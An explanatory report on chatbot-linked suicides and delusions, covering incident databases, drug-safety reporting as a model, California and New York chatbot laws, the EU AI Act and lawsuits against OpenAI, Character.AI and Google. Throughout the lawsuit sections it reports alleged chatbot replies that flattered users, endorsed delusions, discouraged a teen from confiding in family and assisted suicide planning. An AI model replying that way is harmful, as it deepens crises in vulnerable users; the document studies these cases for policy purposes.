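- OECD's *14-Year-Old’s Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024), from December, mentions the Daenerys character. It also treats as fact that he mistook the chatbot's company for a real human relationship, a point on which accounts differ.
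- OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026), from March, names neither the boy nor the character, but the age, the app and the outcome match.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Software compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, but it may not recognise that a story about parents campaigning for a new law concerns the same event as one about a lawsuit. A death that leads to lawsuits and hearings stays in the news for years, so the monitor is especially likely to list it again.

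Incident databases also sometimes err by combining many cases into one entry. The OECD's entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers dozens of cases that medical professionals had reported.

Human editors do better, though not perfectly. The database groups 38 reports of Sewell's death under one incident, and its editors added the 2026 settlement to the timeline. His case also appears in a separate incident about chatbots posing as therapists, which the editors note. The database files "variants", cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first reported incident, so a second death very like Sewell's could be filed under his.

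Neither total measures the number of victims. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper based on the OECD's data, uses them to track shares of media coverage, which is safer. The collections can alert people to a new kind of failure, but only after a journalist has heard of it. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney was on Microsoft's forum for more than two months before the press noticed it. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings.

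### How drug safety reporting works

Drug regulators faced a similar problem in the early 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide had injured thousands of unborn children. They began to collect adverse event reports. These describe harm that followed the use of a product, and are made before anyone knows whether the product caused it. Varenicline, a pill that helps people stop smoking, went through every step of the process.

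Drug safety monitoring starts with a report, which must include a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and an event, but not proof that the drug caused the event. In the United States, doctors and patients may report events, while manufacturers must report serious and unexpected ones to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days. After varenicline went on sale in 2006, some reports described suicidal thoughts and deaths by suicide.

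The FDA then pools the reports, so that three odd cases in three cities appear side by side. Analysts look for a signal, meaning a pattern that deserves investigation. They cannot calculate how often a drug causes harm, because few people report that a drug went well. They can compare proportions instead:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of a drug's reports that describe a particular event, divided by the same share for all other drugs. If a similar database for chatbots showed delusions in 60 of 200 reports about one model and 180 of 1,800 reports about other models, the ratio would be 0.30 / 0.10, or 3. Analysts commonly look more closely at a ratio of 2 or more if it is based on at least three cases.

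The next step is to investigate whether the drug caused the reported harm. Varenicline might not have, because people who give up nicotine often feel low, and smokers already have more depression than other people. In 2009 the FDA put its strongest warning on the label and required a large randomised trial. The trial, of about 8,000 smokers, found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects, and the FDA removed the warning in December 2016. With other drugs, the investigation confirms the signal and the manufacturer withdraws the product.

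The trial did not confirm the many alarming reports about varenicline. The same reporting system would probably produce similar false alarms about chatbots, because people who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot for company.

### What would carry over to chatbots

The basic rule would carry over easily. A family could report a death without hiring a lawyer or proving anything, and a regulator could compare reports about different companies' products. Adding a warning, setting an age limit or retraining a model is roughly equivalent to changing a drug's label, and companies can withdraw a model as they withdraw a drug.

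Identifying the product would be harder for a chatbot than for a drug such as varenicline, whose tablets are much alike. A chatbot varies with its version, settings and history, and users often don't know which version they had. Even with the full logs, Moore and colleagues could not work out which model nine of their 19 participants had used. The company would need to supply that information for a report to be useful.

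Chatbots also have no prescriber. A doctor who prescribes varenicline knows the patient is taking it and can ask about mood at the next visit, but psychiatric staff may never learn that a patient talks to ChatGPT all night. Publicity would also distort the figures, as it does with drugs. A widely read story about ChatGPT and delusions would prompt more reports of delusions linked to ChatGPT, and the ratio would rise even if the product had not changed.

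Chatbot companies could report exposure more accurately than drug companies, which rarely know whether a patient took a pill. A chatbot company may have every message, with the time and the model version, and it knows how many people used that version. It could therefore supply the number of users, which is needed to calculate rates of harm and which drug regulators have to estimate from prescriptions. But the company usually doesn't know what happened to the user afterward, while the family or the hospital does.

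American law requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, usually within 30 days. The rule does not cover ChatGPT and Character.AI because their makers do not offer them for diagnosis or treatment, no matter how many people use them that way.

### Proposals for sharing company records

Moore and colleagues, who had to rely on volunteers for chat logs, propose that companies share anonymised adverse event data with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include borderline events, meaning worrying patterns of use that led to no reported harm. They would also have companies publish their safety studies whatever the results.

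The borderline events may be the most valuable part of this, because they would supply some of the comparison cases that the 19 logs lack. If many users spend weeks on a secret theory of physics and then lose interest, comparing them with Allan Brooks would help researchers recognise danger earlier. Researchers would still need a random sample of ordinary long conversations, because borderline cases are ones that a person or a classifier has already flagged as worrying.

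Classifiers would have to find most of these events, and Moore and colleagues are wary of relying on them. Users have many euphemisms for suicide, and the team had to revise its own labelling tool several times before it could separate role-play from sincere statements. They recommend manual checks and published methods for any figure based on automated labels.

Morrin and colleagues call their analysis of 185 reports "preliminary signal detection", a middle stage of the drug safety process. They want surveillance that follows users forward in time and links harm to particular releases and updates. In a press release from the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote California's first companion chatbot law, a supporter argued for a "public health obligation" to monitor these products for harm, especially suicidal acts.

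Another proposal is to notify affected users. Moore and colleagues mention a December 2025 letter from 42 state attorneys general to chatbot developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Among other things, the attorneys general asked companies to tell people who had received such replies, much as they would after a data breach. It is hard to predict how a person experiencing a delusion would react to that notice, particularly if the delusion is about the company.

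### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so a general assistant that people also confide in may well be covered.

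An operator must have a protocol for preventing replies that promote suicide and must publish its details. It must also refer suicidal users to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not human. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

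Starting on 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols. The report may contain nothing else, and the office will post the data online.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the service has grown or because the company has made its classifier more sensitive. A company whose classifier misses half of the suicidal messages would report fewer referrals than a competitor that detects more of them. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If each of those had been a formal referral, the total would have included all of them without showing that he died.

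An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required operators to undergo regular outside audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, *Companion chatbots*. The final law still requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it does not require companies to report the measurements. The Daily Journal noted that the law also gives no guidance on suitable methods.

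On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, officially named Adam's Law. It was part of a set of bills on children's internet use, which Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), addresses many of the mechanisms behind the earlier cases. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children must by default limit them to an hour a session and two hours a day, and turn off memory between conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. They must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or giving excessive praise.

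Adam's Law also requires an operator to notify a parent, where practicable, and keep the relevant messages for at least three years if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations. This would preserve messages like Sewell's last ones, which his mother was not allowed to read. The law would not release them automatically, but parents could still request a child's data under the state's privacy act.

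The law does not require the operator to tell the state about the death. Operators must let outsiders report child safety incidents to them, so each company collects the complaints about itself. By 1 January 2028, the Attorney General must also open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots, and the wording does not restrict it to children. Larger operators must have an independent child safety audit by 2029. The Attorney General will receive a summary of the audit, and the public will receive a shorter one. Any full report that the Attorney General obtains will stay confidential.

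The legislature again removed provisions that would have helped outsiders. The July version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), would have let people read other reports submitted to a company and let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data, but the final text does neither.

Adam's Law may also leave a gap in the protection of minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards them, and California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, but the replacement duties start on 1 July. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, the three-hour reminders would not be compulsory for the first half of that year.

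### New York, federal action and the European Union

New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law does not require companies to report incidents.

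A federal executive order has made the future of state AI laws less certain. The law firm Nelson Mullins notes that the order lacks the force of an act of Congress but may lead states to adjust their timetables while courts consider the constitutional questions.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Chai, to answer questions that included how they test for and monitor harm to children. The FTC can use such an inquiry to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can obtain internal records that no incident database has, but the answers go to the FTC, and the orders create no continuing duty to report.

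American laws on incidents at frontier AI companies mostly do not cover these deaths. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include injuries after the theft or loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A chatbot's ordinary reply to one suicidal user fits none of these. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar focus but sets a 72-hour deadline.

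The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as a person's death or serious harm to someone's health. This wording can cover the death of a single user. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A company can still avoid reporting a death by deciding that its model did not lead to it, though an investigation should settle that question. The duty would not have covered Pierre's death, because the model involved, GPT-J, is far too small to qualify.

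The Act also requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and it bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Its other incident-reporting duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which are defined by uses such as hiring and credit scoring and do not normally include companion chatbots.

| Law | What the company must report or disclose | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
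| New York companion law | That the chatbot is AI | Users | 5 November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Its crisis protocol | The public | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly | 1 July 2027 |
| Adam's Law | A child's known death or serious self-harm linked to the chats | A parent | 1 July 2027 |
| Adam's Law | Summary of a child safety audit | Attorney General, with a shorter public version | First audit by 1 January 2029 |
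| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | New York State | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incidents, including a death | AI Office | 2 August 2025 |

None of the companion laws in the table requires a count of delusions. Delusions were the most common problem in the Danish records and appeared in more than half of the 185 reports.

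### Privacy, over-reporting and liability

A conversation about suicide can identify the user even without a name, because it may mention a school or an illness or include a distinctive phrase. SB 243 avoids this by requiring only totals, which are much less useful. As a compromise, the Human Line Project removed identifiers before researchers received its reports and kept the free text out of public view. A first report on a chatbot would not need to include the messages. The date, the model version, whether memory was on, what the classifier detected and what happened to the user would be enough to reveal a pattern. Investigators could request the log later, with the consent of the user or family.

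Over-reporting is a serious objection to any scheme that relies on signs of distress. OpenAI estimates that well over a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. The FDA receives roughly two million reports a year for all drugs combined, so a rule that required a report for every such user would, within weeks, produce too many reports for the serious cases to be noticed. A duty limited to deaths, hospital admissions and suicide attempts that the company has learned of would produce far fewer reports. Researchers could study the milder signs through samples, as Moore and colleagues' proposal would allow.

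Companies also fear that their reports will become evidence against them. Under American drug rules, a report is not an admission that the product caused the harm, and patients can still sue. Neither California chatbot law includes a similar clause. Adam's Law may also discourage companies from investigating, because the duty to notify a parent of a death begins only when the operator "knows" of it. A duty to investigate credible reports from relatives would weaken that incentive.

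The July 2026 analysis lists industry objections to SB 1119. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties overly prescriptive, TechNet said they overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network argued that start-ups would bear disproportionate costs. The final law exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from audits until 2032. That exemption is reasonable, but cost is a weaker argument against incident reports, which cost much less than audits. Small companies can also have many users. Chai had 5 million when its founders learned of Pierre's death.

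## Lawsuits and the question of who is liable

A lawsuit can force a chatbot company to hand over records that no reporting law requires it to publish. Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son Sewell, filed in October 2024, was the first wrongful-death case against an AI company in the United States, according to her lawyers. By December 2026, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, and nine states had sued the company separately. None of these cases had reached a verdict, so almost everything in them about what caused the harm was still an allegation.

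### The legal theories

Most of the suits rely on product liability law. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the product's design was unsafe and caused the harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care to the person who was harmed and was careless.

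| Theory | What the plaintiff must show | Deployment choices under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | An unsafe design caused the harm | Human-like personas, persistent memory, no age check |
| Failure to warn | The company left out a warning that would have changed what happened | Offering the app to children without telling parents about the risks |
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and broke it | Releasing a model after too little safety testing |
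| Consumer deception | The company misled people about the product | A 12+ age rating, public claims of safety, characters that claim to be human |

One suit can combine all of these. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also lists "negligent undertaking", which applies when someone takes on a protective task and does it carelessly. An obvious example would be a company that uses a classifier to detect suicidal messages but does nothing when it finds them.

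### The ruling in Garcia

Character Technologies, its two founders and Google asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's case before hearing evidence. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway mostly refused, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim. On that assumption, Conway wrote that the defendants, by releasing the app, "created a foreseeable risk of harm", but she did not rule on whether Garcia's allegations were true.

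The claims for design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deception survived. Garcia's failure-to-warn claim alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. Conway allowed the deception claim based on the allegation that Sewell believed the characters were real, which *The New York Times* had disputed. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell rather than at Garcia.

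Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model was first built at Google, that Google supplied computing power the app needed to run, and that Google's researchers had documented the dangers of such models. If so, Google could be liable as the maker of a defective part and for knowingly helping to distribute the product. Conway added that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used similar technology that Google had made public. By that reasoning, EleutherAI, which published the model that Chai adapted for Eliza, would probably not be liable for what Chai did with it.

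Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms. The case ended before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes, so no court has decided whether Character.AI was defective or whether it contributed to Sewell's death.

### Product or service

Strict liability applies to products, so companies argue that a chatbot is a service. Courts have long separated a product from the ideas it contains. They have refused to apply strict liability to the contents of *Dungeons & Dragons* books or to a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product in a case alleging that it distracted a driver, who then hit someone.

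Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it rather than ideas expressed in it. Her examples of design choices were the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks and of ways for users to report problems or exclude indecent content.

This line is easy to apply to an age check, which has nothing to do with what the model writes, but much harder to apply to sycophancy. A reply that endorses a delusion consists of words and ideas, but the company's training made that reply more likely. If everything that training influences counts as design, then every reply does. Conway did not have to settle this, because she accepted that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

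Her ruling applied Florida law and does not bind the California judge hearing the cases against OpenAI. In those cases OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Courts in California have disagreed about how to treat social media platforms. In 2023 a state court dismissed a design claim against Facebook because it considered the platform more like a service, while a federal court examined the disputed features of several platforms one by one. The federal court's approach, described in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), lets plaintiffs proceed without first proving that software in general is a product.

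Even if courts decide that OpenAI's chatbot is not a product, the families could still win by proving negligence. That is harder than proving strict liability, because they would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and what a careful company would have done. But in March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features, even though the court had declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

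The families also have difficulty identifying the defect. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. A company could argue that no engineer designed the fatal reply, and that no one can identify a safer design that would have prevented it. This argument is weak when the alleged defect is in features such as memory, age limits or parental alerts, because people made those design choices deliberately.

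Comparisons between models may also help the families. The older GPT-4 Turbo produced less delusional content than GPT-4o in *DelusionEval*, which is some evidence that a safer model was possible when OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) still described whether the chatbot is a product or a service as a central question in the OpenAI cases. No ruling on that question and no trial date in those cases was known by then.

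### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment gives users a right to receive its chatbots' output, much as it protects dialogue in video games. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

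She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett suggested that when a platform's staff write a rule to remove certain posts, the software carries out a human choice about what to express. If they let a language model decide what to remove, it is less clear that any person has made such a choice.

The free-speech group FIRE urged an immediate appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) called Conway's analysis cursory and argued that she had overlooked how expressive language models are. It also warned that early rulings on a new technology can set the default for decades. In July 2025, Conway refused to send the question to a higher court, and the settlement then ended the case.

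FIRE reasonably argues that people shape what a chatbot expresses, since a company writes the system prompt and decides which replies to reward. But a company that uses this argument to claim the output as its own expression also becomes easier to hold responsible for harmful replies, because it can less easily present them as statistical accidents.

The same tension affects Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. A social network can say that a user wrote the harmful post, but a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model. The law firm Houston Harbaugh asks whether a developer can claim immunity as a neutral publisher of such text. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI reportedly argued that Section 230 barred the claims. Conway's order in Garcia does not mention the law, and in May 2026 the National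 Law Review still treated it as an open issue for AI companies. The defence looks weak where the model generated the harmful words, though it would be stronger if a chatbot had only repeated a passage from someone else's website.

### Misuse, earlier illness and foreseeability

In the Raine case, OpenAI argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Breaking the terms of use does not automatically defeat a product claim, because manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee that a teenager might ask a homework tool about suicide. The defence is stronger for any replies that Adam obtained by disguising what he wanted.

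What a company could foresee also depends on when the harm occurred. Adam died before OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long conversations, so his family needs other evidence of what the company knew by then, while Mathias Habib's family can cite the statement directly because he died after it.

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. In Florida, a defendant usually has a duty to prevent suicide only if it has custody of the person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of Sewell. But Conway found a possible duty on the ground that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions.

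OpenAI has also disputed foreseeability in a case about harm to other people. A woman sued the company over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be less convincing in the Raine case if the family is right that OpenAI's systems repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

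Earlier illness is a stronger defence on cause than on duty. A company that worsens a vulnerable person's condition can be liable for the added harm, but the plaintiff has to show that there was some. In civil cases the usual standard is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. If chatbot use multiplies the risk of an outcome by R, the share of cases among users that would not otherwise have happened is:

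(R − 1) / R

This share passes 50% only when R is greater than 2. Suppose that a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by 10%, so that R is 1.1. On the earlier estimate of 108,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's users without any effect from chatbots, that would mean nearly 11,000 additional deaths a year. Yet judging by the statistics alone, the probability that any one of the total deaths would not have happened without the chatbot would be only about 9%. A product could therefore cause thousands of deaths without any family being able to prove its case from population data.

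Nobody knows the value of R, so these cases will depend on evidence about individuals. A transcript in which a chatbot discourages someone from telling their family can raise the probability that the chatbot caused the harm well above the average for all users, while evidence that the person had already made a plan can lower it.

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

In November 2025 lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs, including Allan Brooks, asked California's courts to combine their cases. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed on 3 February 2026 and combined 12 cases from four counties (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The proceeding, called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431, lets one judge decide shared questions and supervise the exchange of evidence. It is not a class action, so each plaintiff still has to prove what happened to a particular person.

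OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge was appointed, which delayed the Raine family's suit, filed the previous August. By December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal.

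In their petition, the plaintiffs argued that the cases belonged together partly because they involved the same version of ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the proceeding as about whether GPT-4o is defective. The Habib case doesn't fit this description well. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Mathias died in April, so at least his last conversations must have been with a later model. His family will have to show that the newer model had a similar fault, or rely on OpenAI's choices that did not depend on the model, such as not alerting an adult.

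First County Bank's case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The bank sued in state court for Adams's estate in December 2025. Later that month the administrator of Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court. Both suits allege that GPT-4o reinforced Soelberg's paranoia. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, the administrator alleges that the chatbot told Soelberg he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

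OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because it overlapped with the first. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged violence towards Adams was a different question from whether it encouraged Soelberg to harm himself, and that OpenAI might have known about one risk but not the other. The ruling allows both suits to continue without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

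Courts can also restrict a chatbot's use long before they decide who is liable. In April 2026, another San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked after his former girlfriend sued (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account before the order.

Google, like OpenAI and Character.AI, has been sued over its chatbot. In the suit, a North Carolina couple alleges that a version of Gemini on school laptops drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and helped her plan suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

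### The suits by the states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents. As evidence, they cite replies that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, or assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also object to the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

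OpenAI answered that it had built strong protections for different ages and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

A state suing over deception generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. It can focus on what the company told the public and what its staff knew at the time, both of which are easier to document than a user's state of mind. A state could therefore win without any court deciding whether ChatGPT makes people ill. The penalties and court orders could still lead the company to change the product for everyone in that state.

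There is less separate evidence than the number of suits suggests. The eight states share outside lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. Nine state courts may reach different conclusions from largely the same allegations.

### What lawsuits reveal and what they distort

Much of the public evidence about these cases comes from lawsuits. The Raine complaint disclosed how often OpenAI's classifiers had flagged Adam's messages, a figure that no incident database contains and no current law would have required OpenAI to publish. As cases proceed, plaintiffs can also demand internal test results, risk assessments and records of design decisions. Chambers notes that companies may have to produce such material long before trial, even in cases they eventually win. Any OpenAI records showing what its staff knew about sycophancy before it launched GPT-4o would be better evidence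 than either side's account.

Lawyers choose cases they think they can win, which favours users who left long transcripts on devices their families could open. It also favours cases against the largest company. The plaintiffs' petition cites a report that about 72% of chatbot users had used ChatGPT, so OpenAI would face most of the suits even if its product were no more dangerous than its competitors'.

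The law also affects how lawyers tell each story. A product liability claim needs a defect, so plaintiffs' lawyers emphasise the chatbot's memory, flattery and human-like manners and say less about a user's divorce or earlier illness, while the defence has the opposite incentive. The petition states that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which is more than the studies described earlier have established. Some phrases may recur across complaints because the same law firm wrote them, rather than because users had similar experiences.

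Both sides quote selectively, and the full record is often not public. Adam's transcripts are sealed, so outsiders cannot check the family's excerpts or OpenAI's count of referrals to help. A trial would probably make more of the conversation public and let each side question the other's experts. A settlement can compensate a family years earlier, but it usually leaves the dispute about cause unresolved, as Garcia's did.
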